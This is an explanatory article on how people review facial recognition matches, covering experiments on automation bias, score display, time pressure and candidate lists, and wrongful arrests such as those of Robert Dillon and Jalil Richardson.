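At a border, almost everyone carries their own passport. When few pairs of faces show different people, reviewers get used to answering "same" and miss more of the mismatches, even without a machine. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, recreated these conditions by showing Londoners 160 pairs of men's faces, 16 of which were mismatches. They used the unaltered answers of a real system, which classified every pair correctly. Participants knew that the system had been over 99.9 per cent accurate on similar tests.

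Participants rated each pair of faces on their own, then rated it again after seeing the system's output. In one experiment, 54 people saw a similarity score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 or above meant a match. In the other, 56 people saw only "match" or "mismatch". Accuracy improved by about the same amount in both groups, but nobody reached the 100 per cent they would have achieved by agreeing with the system every time.

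People who saw scores changed their ratings a good deal when a score was far from 0.5 and much less when it was close. Those who saw only the answer changed their ratings by similar amounts for clear and borderline pairs, so they were too confident about the borderline ones. They also leaned more towards "same", which led them to miss more of the pairs that showed different people.

Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend showing scores. But in their third experiment, 111 people judged the same pairs without any machine and leaned towards "same" about as much as those who saw bare answers, so it is less clear that the bare answers did harm. More likely, the rarity of impostors causes the bias and scores reduce it. However, the researchers ran the score and answer experiments one after the other and did not randomly assign people between them, so the groups may also have differed in other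 ways.

Carragher and Hancock found no significant benefit from adding a score to the machine's answer, even though they gave the wrong answers scores close to the threshold, which might have made a careful reader suspicious. Their participants could only answer "same" or "different", which may have hidden a smaller change in confidence. Mueller's system made no mistakes, so her experiments could not show whether a score helps people catch them.

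The US Department of Justice's advice to consider automation bias before showing scores to reviewers therefore remains reasonable, but these experiments do not show that hiding scores is safer. Whether scores help reviewers depends largely on where the software's mistakes fall on its scale. A score of 0.52 is a useful warning if false matches cluster just above 0.5. But a search of a large police database may return a stranger with a high score, and a reviewer who adjusts her confidence to the score will be more confident in a wrong answer. Participants in London also had an explanation of the scale and its threshold, unlike the officer who received the "93 percent match" for Robert Dillon.

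### Two seconds to look

Reviewers often have little time. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 Americans 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After the photographs disappeared, participants said whether the two faces matched. They then saw the machine's answer and could change their own, but did not see the faces again. Participants knew that the machine was right on 92.3 per cent of the pairs.

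People's accuracy rose from 65.3 per cent before they saw the machine's answer to 78.9 per cent afterwards. Those who had seen the faces for two seconds changed their answers on 17.7 per cent of pairs, compared with 14.8 per cent for those who had ten seconds, and they benefited more from the changes. An earlier version of the experiment with easier faces produced a similar pattern that was not statistically significant.

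Participants had to give their own answer before seeing the machine's, so the experiment shows which answers they changed. For each level of confidence, the table gives the share of all pairs on which people switched to the machine's answer. That total includes pairs on which they already agreed with the machine and had no reason to switch.

| Confidence in first answer | Switched when the machine was right | Switched when the machine was wrong |
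|---|---|---|
| Guess | 30% | 33% |
| Probably | 16% | 15.4% |
| Definitely | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Participants were more likely to switch to the machine's answer when they were unsure of their own, but they apparently had little idea of whether the machine was right. They switched to a correct answer 1,513 times and to a wrong one 138 times. That ratio of about 11 to 1 is close to the machine's overall ratio of 12 correct answers to 1 wrong. Participants thus got most of the benefit of the machine's accuracy by following it when in doubt, but they did not filter out its mistakes.

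Time pressure did not significantly increase the number of machine errors that people accepted. This is weak reassurance, because the machine made only two mistakes at each viewing time. On the pairs it got wrong, accuracy fell relative to people's first answers by 44 per cent after a two-second look and 31 per cent after a ten-second look. The fall was larger under time pressure, as the researchers had predicted. Hua and colleagues say a longer test is needed to settle the question.

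### Who trusts the machine

Some people improved much more than others with the machine's help. "Computer says" reports that, among the 101 participants who worked with the 97.6 per cent machine, those who would choose a computer's help again improved by 12.9 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for those who would have preferred a human's help. However, participants were asked about their preference after the task, so those who had done well with the computer may have come to like it for that reason.

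The team therefore ran a new experiment with 160 people, this time asking about trust both before and after the task. The simulated machine was right 95 per cent of the time. People who trusted it more relative to their confidence in themselves gained more from its help. Both trusting and distrustful participants were still less accurate on average than the machine, but a few people got every pair right, accepting all of its correct answers and catching all of its mistakes.

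When a machine is right 19 times in 20, participants can raise their scores just by agreeing with it more often, so the link between trust and improvement does not show that trusting people are better at noticing its mistakes. General attitudes toward artificial intelligence also seem to matter less than how people compare the system with themselves. Mueller and colleagues asked participants ten questions about their trust in artificial intelligence, and the answers were unrelated to how much people improved. Participants who were better at matching faces on their own made somewhat better use of the system, although Carragher and Hancock had found no such link.

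It would be a mistake for a police force to respond to this research by encouraging reviewers to trust the software more. That would probably raise their average accuracy on tests like these, but it could also make them accept more false matches, and a reviewer is useful only if they do more than repeat the software's answer.

### From pairs of faces to a police search

Hardly any of the participants compared faces for a living. They were students, paid volunteers and people recruited online, and mistakes had no consequences for them. Carragher and Hancock argue that the results still matter because many professionals who check faces are no better at it than the public. That argument is fair for an untrained officer who runs an occasional search, but it applies less to forensic examiners, who are more accurate and may spend weeks on one comparison. Working reviewers may also be more careful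 because they know a mistake can have serious consequences, or less careful because they have long experience with software that is usually right.

The task also differed from a police search. Participants judged one pair at a time, labeled "same" or "different", while a police reviewer commonly sees a ranked list of candidates. The experiments did not test whether a face's first place on such a list influences people as much as the word "same". The researchers also assigned the wrong labels at random or reversed correct answers, rather than using the software's real mistakes. Lookalikes that fool an algorithm may be harder for people too.

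The biggest difference may be how often the machine is right. In the experiments with accurate machines, the answer was right at least nine times in ten, so following it was a good policy. The top candidate in a police search without a threshold may be wrong much more often, since the offender may not be in the database. The table shows how the example reviewer, with a sensitivity of 2, would judge 100 top-ranked candidates if seeing them at the top of the list lowered her criterion from 0 to −0.5.

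| Top candidates who are the right person | Accepted with criterion 0 | Accepted with criterion −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 76 right, 2 wrong | 84 right, 3 wrong |
| 50 of 100 | 42 right, 8 wrong | 47 right, 15 wrong |
| 20 of 100 | 17 right, 13 wrong | 19 right, 25 wrong |

In the first row, the small shift leads reviewers to find eight more offenders and wrongly identify about one more innocent person. In the last row, the same shift leads them to find two more offenders and wrongly identify 12 more innocent people. The true figures would probably be worse, because the calculation treats the wrong candidates as ordinary strangers rather than lookalikes. A reviewer who learned to rely on the software with clear photographs of people in the database would need to become much more sceptical when the next probe was a blurred still of someone who might not be in it.

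## Can a careful reviewer spot a false match?

Hiding the software's scores and labels helps a reviewer who trusts the machine too much, but it does not help her tell similar faces apart. The faces she sees are the closest lookalikes in a large database, so she may accept the wrong person however hard she tries. Police rely heavily on her judgment. Guidelines from the Major Cities Chiefs Association, quoted in *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), call human review "arguably the most important" step of a search.

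### Eight candidates from a million passports

Australian passport staff use facial recognition to catch people who apply for a second passport under another name. The software compares each applicant's photograph with those of existing passport holders and shows the closest candidates to an officer, who decides whether any of them is the applicant. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) recreated this task with real passport photographs and a program from Cognitec, which also supplies the British police database. In a government test, the program had placed the right person among its top eight candidates in about 90 per cent of searches of 1.6 million mugshots.

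For each applicant, the software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar faces of other people. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. They also shuffled the faces so that the software's ranking could not influence participants. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not there.

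In the first experiment, 36 students judged 300 lists each, with no time limit per list. They were right on 45 per cent of the lists for adults in their forties, 41 per cent for adolescents and young adults, and 39 per cent for children. The second experiment added passport office staff and allowed everyone 18 seconds per list.

| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
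| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The review staff did no better than people with no training, even though they had been in the job for eight years on average and officers in this role checked about 60 such lists a day. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50 per cent but caught no fraudulent applicants.

Ageing explains some of the errors, since the two photographs of an adult were nearly ten years apart on average. But it cannot explain why people picked somebody from a list that did not include the applicant. White and colleagues think these lists were hard because the software, searching a million faces, found closer lookalikes than researchers had found by hand for earlier experiments.

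That explanation fits an unexpected result, which was that participants were right on 52.3 per cent of lists for non-white applicants and 48.1 per cent for white ones. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders were white, so the software had many more white faces to search for a lookalike. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) likewise note that accuracy depends mostly on how many people in the database share the demographic group of the person in the probe image. But White's team had not planned this comparison and offered the explanation only as a possibility.

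Halving a program's benchmark score, as the researchers suggest, is too crude a way to estimate how accurate the software and its users are together. The benchmark covers only searches for people who are in the database, while the users' error rate of about one in two is an average across lists that include the applicant and lists that don't. Fraud is also much rarer in practice than in the experiment, perhaps one application in 400. Staff who rarely see a fraudulent application may get used to answering "not there", which would make them miss more fraudsters but accuse fewer honest applicants.

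### What the specialists did better

The seven facial examiners spent much of their working day comparing faces in detail in suspected fraud cases, and some gave evidence in court. They found the right photograph about 18 percentage points more often than the other groups when the applicant was on the list, and picked a stranger about 25 points less often when the applicant was absent.

The examiners were no less likely than the others to overlook an applicant who was in the list. Their whole advantage came from choosing the wrong face less often. That skill is more valuable to a police force, because a wrong choice can lead to an innocent person's arrest. The examiners still got three lists in ten wrong, but they had only 18 seconds, far less time than an examiner would normally take.

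Seven examiners are too few to measure specialist ability precisely. On lists without the applicant, the examiners' advantage over the review staff fell just short of statistical significance. The study also cannot show that training produced their skill. The passport office did not formally select examiners for ability, but people who were good at the work may have chosen to stay in it. Examiners also worked alongside each other and discussed their decisions, which may have helped.

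Years of service made no measurable difference in either group, but individual staff members' scores ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. White and colleagues therefore recommend testing people before giving them the job. Some evidence on ordinary passport staff is more encouraging. Mueller and colleagues cite a German study in which passport officers outperformed novices.

### Longer lists

Police lists are often much longer than eight images. In *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) tested how list length affects inexperienced and experienced reviewers. According to Argueta and colleagues, the experienced group worked as face examiners for the Australian government and judged lists of 10, 50 or 100 images. With 100 images, both groups found the right person less often, wrongly identified others more often, took longer and felt less confident.

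Reviewers tended to reach correct answers quickly. When they could not find a match in the list, they seemed to guess, and they were often wrong. An officer who spends a long time on a list before choosing a face may deserve less trust than one who recognises a face at once. Shorter lists would reduce such guesses but would also leave out some true matches, like the man whom one algorithm ranked 42nd from a blurred photograph.

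Some lists are much longer than 100 images. Argueta and colleagues report that Michigan State Police had a list of 243 in the case of Robert Williams, who was later wrongfully arrested, and that the examiner chose the ninth image.

Practice may help with such work even if years of service do not. *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (Fitzgerald, 2026) cites the study by Heyer and colleagues, in which professional reviewers who handled one to ten cases a day had an error rate of 24 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for those who handled 11 to 50 and 10 per cent for those who handled more. These figures come from a slide presentation that does not give the list length, so comparing them with White's would be unwise. The lower error rates among busier reviewers may also arise because agencies send the most work to their best reviewers.

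The Italian police system always returns 50 candidates, whether or not the right person is in its database. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) imitated it with 180 untrained people in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*. Participants studied a face for five seconds and then looked for it in a list of 50, where they could click on any candidate to see the two faces side by side. Half of the lists did not contain the person. On those lists, participants picked a stranger 28 per cent of the time when they saw the candidates in a grid, 41 per cent when they saw four at a time and 40 per cent when they saw one at a time.

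Participants who opened more side-by-side views picked slightly more wrong faces. The comparisons probably did not cause the errors, since people who are unsure have more reason to keep checking. Showing similarity percentages with the candidates made no significant difference overall. The results may not apply directly to police work, because many of the faces were computer-generated and participants had to memorise the target first, whereas an officer can keep the probe image on the screen.

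### False matches from four commercial algorithms

The software in White's experiments predates the neural networks that vendors sell today. Better software does not necessarily make the reviewer's job easier. Argueta and colleagues describe an experiment by Clothier and colleagues in which lists from a newer, more accurate algorithm contained more confusable strangers. Examiners did worse with these lists, whether or not the right person was on them.

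Edakoth and colleagues studied the mistakes that current commercial algorithms make. Across four algorithms, they made nearly nine million comparisons between photographs of different people, leaving out twins. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds that gave false match rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. These thresholds divided the false matches into three bands. A pair in the middle band, for example, counts as a match at the one-in-10,000 threshold but not at the one-in-100,000 threshold.

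The researchers took the three highest-scoring false matches from each band and added three mated pairs that scored above all the bands, making 12 pairs for each algorithm. Then 801 untrained volunteers, about 200 per algorithm, each rated one set of 12 on a seven-point certainty scale like the one in the earlier Maryland experiments. They had no time limit and saw neither the algorithm's decision nor any information about its accuracy, so deference to the algorithm cannot explain their mistakes.

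The table gives the share of false matches that volunteers accepted as the same person. The figures for the separate algorithms are calculated from the paper's sensitivities and criteria, using the formulas for those two measures.

| Threshold band (false match rate) | All four | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 6% | 7% | 11% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 10% | 11% | 11% | 10% |
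| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 16% | 24% | 29% | 17% |

Untrained volunteers therefore caught about 92 per cent of the false matches in the loosest band and 79 per cent in the strictest, which were the hardest in the study. According to the paper's discussion, detection "dropped by more than half", but its results do not support this. The share of false matches that people missed more than doubled, from about 8 to 21 per cent, which is less alarming than a halving of detection.

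Volunteers also missed true matches. They accepted only 67 per cent of the pairs that showed the same person, although all of these had higher scores than any of the false matches. Nine of the 12 pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different". Reviewers at a passport gate, where nearly every pair shows the same person, might accept more pairs of both kinds.

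Volunteers' sensitivity fell from 1.81 in the loosest band to 1.24 in the strictest. People score between 1.64 and 1.75 on versions of the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard test whose pairs experts helped to choose. The criterion also fell, from 0.46 to 0.18, which Edakoth and colleagues interpret as volunteers being more willing to answer "same" for pairs from the strictest band.

A simpler explanation is that the volunteers kept the same standard throughout. The pairs came in random order, and nobody knew which band a pair belonged to. The formula measures the criterion from the midpoint between how alike mated and non-mated pairs look on average. When the non-mated pairs look more alike, the midpoint rises, and the criterion falls even if the volunteer demands as much likeness as before. The figures fit this explanation, since the cut-off stays at almost the same distance below the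 average mated pair in all three bands, so the extra errors in the strictest band look like a failure to tell the faces apart.

### Why stricter thresholds leave harder mistakes

Raising the match threshold removes the lowest-scoring false matches, which tend to be the easiest for people to spot. The remaining false matches are between strangers who look unusually alike, so a reviewer will catch a smaller share of them even if her ability has not changed.

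Reviewers miss a larger share of false matches at a stricter threshold, but that is not a reason to lower it, because far fewer errors get through overall. Suppose the software makes 10 million comparisons between different people. At a threshold of one in 1,000, it produces 10,000 false matches, and reviewers who miss errors at the rates in the table would let nearly 900 through. At one in 100,000, it produces 100 false matches, and reviewers would let about 21 through, less than a fortieth as many. Both numbers would probably be lower in practice, because the researchers chose the hardest pairs in each band.

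A police search without a threshold lacks this benefit but still gives the reviewer hard cases. In a database of 10 million strangers, the top 50 candidates are the one in 200,000 whose faces score as most similar to the probe. If the probe is clear and behaves like the photographs in the experiment, every stranger on that list belongs in the study's hardest band or beyond it. The top ten would be one in a million or rarer, a range where Edakoth and colleagues had too few pairs to test people. The same reasoning applies to White's lists, where the software picked eight faces from more than a million.

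Reviewers may do worse with real probe images. The volunteers saw faces from the front, with neutral expressions and even lighting. Surveillance images often have few pixels between the eyes, a count that *Peepers & Pixels* treats as a key measure of quality. Edakoth and colleagues expect their findings to extend to candidate lists, but they tested only single pairs. They also expect trained examiners to catch more errors than their volunteers did. White's findings on examiners give this some support, but Edakoth and colleagues tested no specialists.

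### Whose mistakes can people catch?

Although the four algorithms were about equally accurate, volunteers accepted 29 per cent of the hardest false matches from C and 16 per cent from A. In the strictest band, A and D each showed statistically significant differences from both B and C.

Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms rely on much the same features as people do. If an algorithm and a reviewer both go mainly by the shape of the eyes and mouth, both will mistake two strangers who share those features for the same person. An algorithm that relies on features people hardly notice will make different mistakes, some of which a person may spot at a glance. A buyer who wants human review to add protection should prefer the second algorithm if the two are otherwise equally good.

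The study did not test this explanation, and the ranking of the algorithms is less reliable than the sample of 801 volunteers makes it seem. Each algorithm's result in each band is based on only three pairs of faces. One unusually similar pair could account for much of C's poor result, and three different pairs might change the ranking. Adding volunteers would measure more exactly how hard those three pairs are, but would provide little information about the algorithm's other false matches. The overall rise in errors from the loosest band to the strictest is more convincing, because it is based on more pairs and appeared with all four algorithms.

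Edakoth and colleagues recommend that buyers consider how well reviewers catch an algorithm's mistakes, but even buyers who accept the ranking cannot act on it, because the paper identifies the algorithms only as A, B, C and D. A police force cannot find out whether it already owns C, or ask C's vendor why people miss so many of the algorithm's errors.

A force could run a similar test without seeing any source code. It would need a working copy of each product, the scores, and photographs of a few thousand people whose identities it knew. It could then show its reviewers each product's highest-scoring false matches, mixed with true matches and without the machine's answer. The force would need more than three pairs per band to choose between products. NIST, which already tests vendors' algorithms and names them in its results, could do this on a larger scale. Whoever runs the test would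 need to repeat it whenever a vendor replaced its algorithm, since a new version may make different mistakes.

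## What happens when police act on machine matches?

A false match harms someone only when an officer acts on it, and the experiments with volunteers stop before that point. Most of the evidence about what happens next comes from lawsuits and news reports about people American police arrested by mistake. These cases show how an error can get past several officers in turn, but not how often it does. In Britain, researchers have also watched officers respond to live facial recognition and counted the results.

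### Robert Dillon's case

The fullest account of such an arrest is the ACLU's complaint on behalf of Robert Dillon, the Fort Myers man whose name came back with a "93 percent match". The complaint contains allegations, not findings, and many of its claims about what officers failed to do rest on what Dillon's lawyers believe.

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a Jacksonville Beach McDonald's repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. He left after she refused and called her mother. The next morning an officer watched the restaurant's surveillance footage and photographed the screen twice with his phone. The man's face was turned away from the camera and partly in shadow. Photographing a screen also adds glare and loses detail.

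Police had other leads. The man collected food without ordering at the counter, so he had probably ordered through the restaurant's app, and his account would be linked to a phone number, an email address or a bank card. The manager told the investigator that the man was a regular customer, so older footage might have contained better pictures of him. The ACLU believes that the investigator never asked for the account details or the older footage. The investigator searched booking photographs and the county's sex offender register without success, then sent the phone pictures to neighbouring agencies.

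On 15 December a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that a search had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The ACLU believes the sergeant did not mention the quality of the picture, the other candidates or their scores, and did not warn that the result was only a lead. That afternoon the investigator called Dillon. Dillon remembers the investigator saying that he was looking at the mugshot and the footage and was "convinced it was you". Dillon answered that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that skin cancer had left him with a scar from his hairline to his nose. After the call, Dillon contacted his local police and the Jacksonville Beach police, and both told him it sounded like a hoax or a scam.

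In January 2024 another officer showed the restaurant manager a line-up of six photographs, and she picked Dillon, writing that she was "100% percent sure". Two days later an analyst reported that licence plate cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles anywhere in the county around the date of the incident. This was weak evidence in his favour, since he could have travelled in another car, but it fitted what he had told the investigator. The case file has no entries for the next six months.

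On 31 July the investigator applied for an arrest warrant, citing the 93 per cent match and stating that the manager had chosen "the same subject" as the facial recognition search. According to the ACLU, the application left out the phone call, the scar, the plate-camera results, the poor picture and the manager's remark about a regular customer. It also omitted that Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. A judge signed the warrant the next day. A deputy arrested Dillon on 26 August, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest, once his lawyer supplied evidence that he was at work on the day of the incident, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man*.

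Each agency involved has pointed to another. The deputy who arrested Dillon told him, "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville." The Jacksonville Beach police said only that they submit all warrant requests to the State Attorney's Office, which decides whether to go ahead. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, told the local broadcaster Action News Jax that he would "probably kick you out of my office" if an officer offered him a facial recognition hit as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. He said he could not comment on the other department's investigation, although his sergeant had supplied the "93% match".

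### How a line-up repeats the machine's error

The ACLU argues that the manager's identification only repeated the software's mistake. The identification seemed to confirm the search result, and it probably did more than anything else to make the case look solid.

As Lerer argued in the Miles case, a suspect whom software chose for his looks may be the only person in the line-up who closely resembles the offender. Carefully choosing the "fillers", the people police know to be innocent, does not solve this. Police choose them to look like the suspect, so they resemble the offender only indirectly.

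A calculation with invented but plausible rates shows how much this matters. Suppose a witness picks out a guilty suspect six times in ten. If police found an innocent suspect through, say, a car's number plate, the witness picks him one time in 20. An identification is then 0.6 / 0.05 = 12 times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent. If software chose an innocent suspect because he looks like the culprit, the witness might pick him four times in ten, and the ratio falls to 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The odds of guilt after an identification are the odds before the line-up multiplied by this ratio.

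| Chance of guilt before the line-up | How police found the suspect | After one witness picks him | After two witnesses pick him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Number plate | 92% | 99% |
| 50% | Facial recognition | 60% | 69% |
| 20% | Number plate | 75% | 97% |
| 20% | Facial recognition | 27% | 36% |

An investigator who treats the line-up like any other will think the case nearly proved when the odds of guilt may be little better than even. Where there are two witnesses, even the lower figures may be too high, because the calculation treats their choices as independent when a likeness strong enough to fool one witness will often fool the other.

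The manager in Dillon's case said she had seen the man several times before, which should have made her a better witness than most. It was also a reason to doubt her choice, because if the man was a regular, he probably lived nearby, and Dillon lived at the other end of the state. The girl was the only person known to have spoken to the man at length, and police never showed her any photographs.

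In *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (2024), ACLU lawyer Wessler argues that extra investigative steps can make an unreliable result worse. A line-up can do this, but the restaurant's order records would not have, because they did not depend on Dillon's appearance and could have identified someone else.

### Three other arrests

In April 2025 a man bought a car from someone he met in a Jacksonville supermarket car park, and later learned that it was stolen. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a facial recognition search on a picture from the car park's cameras and got what it called an "85% match" to Jalil Richardson, who lived about 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. Police arrested Richardson in March 2026. He spent 33 days in custody in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail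 After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after his lawyer produced timesheets showing that he had been at work in Charlotte when the seller was in Jacksonville. Richardson says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children because of the arrest.

The sheriff's office rejects the claim that this was an error by artificial intelligence. In a statement quoted in Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*, it said the buyer and his brother had each spent about half an hour with the seller and had each picked Richardson from a line-up. The ACLU's complaint mentions only the buyer's identification. If the sheriff's account is right, police had two witnesses who had a good look at the seller, which is more than many prosecutions have. Prosecutors said these identifications and the 85 per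 cent match established probable cause.

But both witnesses were wrong, and by the sheriff's own account, police showed them Richardson's photograph only after the software had suggested him. The office's claim that facial recognition was not "the deciding factor" is therefore hard to accept. Sheriff Waters said in 2025, before this arrest, that there had "better be a lot more" than a hit. His officers could reasonably have believed that two eyewitnesses met that standard.

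According to INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*, a bank's investigator ran security footage through a facial recognition system and gave Maryland police the name of Kimberlee Williams, from Oklahoma, as a match. The police obtained arrest warrants without running a search of their own, and nobody checked whether she could have been at the scene. In June 2021 officers arrested her at a military base checkpoint while she was delivering food with her daughter. She spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. The jail released her in December, far from home, without a phone or money, and she had lost her job.

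Dillon, Richardson and Williams all lived hundreds of miles from the crime. This is partly because police search large databases, and a stranger's closest lookalike among millions of people may live almost anywhere. Distance gives the investigator an obvious reason to check where the suspect was at the time, although it does not prove innocence, because offenders travel. In Richardson's case, a call to his employer might have been enough.

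A fourth arrest went wrong even though the facial recognition match was correct. An undercover officer in Jacksonville was posing as a 13-year-old girl on the dating app Skout when someone tried to arrange a meeting and sent her two photographs. The sheriff's office ran them through FACESNXT, a search system operated by the Pinellas County sheriff, which matched them to a 38-year-old supermarket manager. Biometric Update reports that a sex offender had copied the photographs from the manager's Facebook page.

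The software correctly identified the man's face, but police took this to mean that he had sent the messages. Even a perfect algorithm or an expert examiner would have confirmed the match. Only evidence about who controlled the account, such as the phone or internet connection used to access it, could have cleared him.

After the man posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his two children, one of them a baby. He lost his job, and the headline of *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) puts the financial cost at $45,000. A judge later ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but a police report covered by the order remained.

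### Fifteen known arrests

The ACLU keeps a list of people whom US police have wrongfully arrested after relying on incorrect facial recognition results. The list had at least seven people in April 2024, 14 in April 2026 and 15 in June 2026, when the ACLU added Richardson. The supermarket manager does not obviously belong on the list, because the result in his case was correct.

The list is evidence that such arrests happen in many places and for similar reasons. It can't be used to calculate an error rate, because that requires dividing the number of wrongful arrests by the number of searches, or by the number of arrests that followed a search, and the United States has no national count of either. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be 1.5 per cent of 1,000 arrests made after searches, but only 0.015 per cent of 100,000.

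The count of 15 is also a minimum. A case reaches the list only if the person learns about the search, can show that it was wrong and gets the attention of a lawyer or journalist. That can take years. Police arrested Williams in 2021, but her case did not become public until April 2026. Someone who pleaded guilty to get out of jail, as Francisco Arteaga did in New Jersey, is unlikely ever to appear on the list. The list's growth may therefore reflect better reporting as well as more mistakes.

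According to the ACLU, witnesses picked the wrong person from a photo line-up in more than half of the 15 cases. This figure can't be used to estimate how often witnesses confirm false matches, because police may well drop a candidate whom a witness rejects, and he will then not appear on a list of arrests. Measuring how often line-ups catch the software's errors would require records of the suspects whom witnesses rejected.

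Most of the people on the list are Black. This is consistent with tests in which many algorithms produced more false matches for Black faces. But Black Americans are also overrepresented in mugshot databases, and police may search for Black suspects more often, so the list alone is not enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

### Alerts in the street

Live scanning gives officers only seconds to decide, but they can ask the person for identification on the spot. In 2019 Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray published the first independent review of the Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition in London. They analysed 42 alerts from six deployments. Officers judged 16 of these not credible and decided to act on the other 26. They lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that the software had matched eight of them correctly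 and 14 incorrectly.

Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene". Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* explains this as officers' tendency to approach anyone the system flagged, even when the person did not match the watchlist. The article calls it a form of automation bias.

The counts support a milder version of that conclusion. Officers rejected 16 alerts, more than a third of the total, so they did not simply obey the software. Nobody verified the rejected alerts, and some may have been correct. If all 16 were false, officers caught roughly half of the false alerts, of which there were at least 30. Their checks helped, but nearly two-thirds of the people they stopped had been misidentified.

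An officer may also have a good reason to stop someone he is unsure about. A short conversation is much less harmful to an innocent person than an arrest, and it can settle the matter. But this justifies the stop only if the officer is willing to let the conversation change his mind. Computer Weekly reports that the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner, as he was on his way home from volunteering. Officers held him for almost 30 minutes, repeatedly demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. This is a clearer sign of over-trust than the original stop, because a misleading resemblance can fool anyone, but the documents gave the officers separate evidence that the match was wrong.

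The software has improved much since the trials. The Metropolitan Police reported more than three million scanned faces, roughly 2,000 alerts and 962 arrests for the year to September 2025. The force counted only ten of the alerts as false, about one in 200. Eight of the ten concerned Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure a difference between groups precisely, and that share is hard to interpret without knowing how many Black people walked past the cameras.

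At that accuracy, an officer who acts on every alert will usually be right, so the presumption to intervene becomes more reasonable. But it also becomes more dangerous for the few people the system gets wrong, because an officer who has never seen a false alert has little reason to believe someone who says they were misidentified. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports that police at a live deployment arrested a 59-year-old roofer after mistaking him for a man who had stolen £300 of furniture. He spent 24 hours in custody and appeared in court before he could clear his name. The group's account includes no reply from the police, and it doesn't make clear whether the system mismatched his face or correctly matched a man whom police had put on the watchlist by mistake.

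### Mobile Fortify

American immigration officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph someone's face and search government databases for the person's name and immigration status. In 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said immigration officials had described a match in the app as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. According to Thompson, they also said an officer could ignore evidence of US citizenship, even a birth certificate, if the app indicated otherwise.

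If that was the policy, officers could have trusted matches without any psychological bias towards the machine, because their agency had told them to. But Thompson, an opponent of the government, was describing what officials had told Congress, and his account does not show what officers did. Testimony in an Oregon court suggests that at least one was more cautious. The agent photographed a detained woman twice, and the app returned two different names. He said he had regarded the first name only as a "maybe". The claim that officers generally treated matches as conclusive is therefore plausible but unproven.

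### Was it automation bias?

The ACLU attributes Dillon's arrest partly to automation bias, and some of the facts fit that explanation. The investigator asked for the plate-camera data and then apparently ignored it. He heard about the scar but, as far as Dillon's lawyers know, did not look for it in the footage. But he told Dillon that he had compared the mugshot with the video himself. He may have honestly mistaken one face for the other, as volunteers did when they accepted an algorithm's highest-scoring false matches without knowing what the algorithm had decided.

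Careless investigation explains more of the timeline than over-trust does. In the five weeks before the sergeant's email, the investigator had no machine result to defer to, yet he failed to ask for the order records or older footage. The six idle months after the line-up also look more like neglect than excessive trust, because an officer who was certain he had found a man who approached children would have had good reason to hurry.

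The same delay is evidence against pressure to close cases as an explanation, and so is the gap of nearly a year between the car sale and Richardson's arrest. Pressure could still have a less obvious effect, since a busy officer who has a name can finish a file with little more work. Biometric Update suggests that saving this work is part of the technology's appeal. But none of these accounts gives the officers' workloads or describes a supervisor demanding an arrest.

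Misunderstood scores probably contributed in two of the cases. The investigator copied "93% match" into Dillon's warrant application, and prosecutors listed the 85 per cent match among their grounds for arresting Richardson. Even after releasing Richardson, the sheriff's office called the score "a probability rating" of how similar the patterns in two photographs are, although a similarity score is not a probability.

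Better labelling of scores might not be enough. The ACLU also describes Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over a $50 sale of crack cocaine. The software gave his match a low score, yet an analyst sent officers his photograph and criminal history and told them he was the likely offender. She later testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but a court upheld his conviction, so the analyst may have identified the right man despite disregarding the low score.

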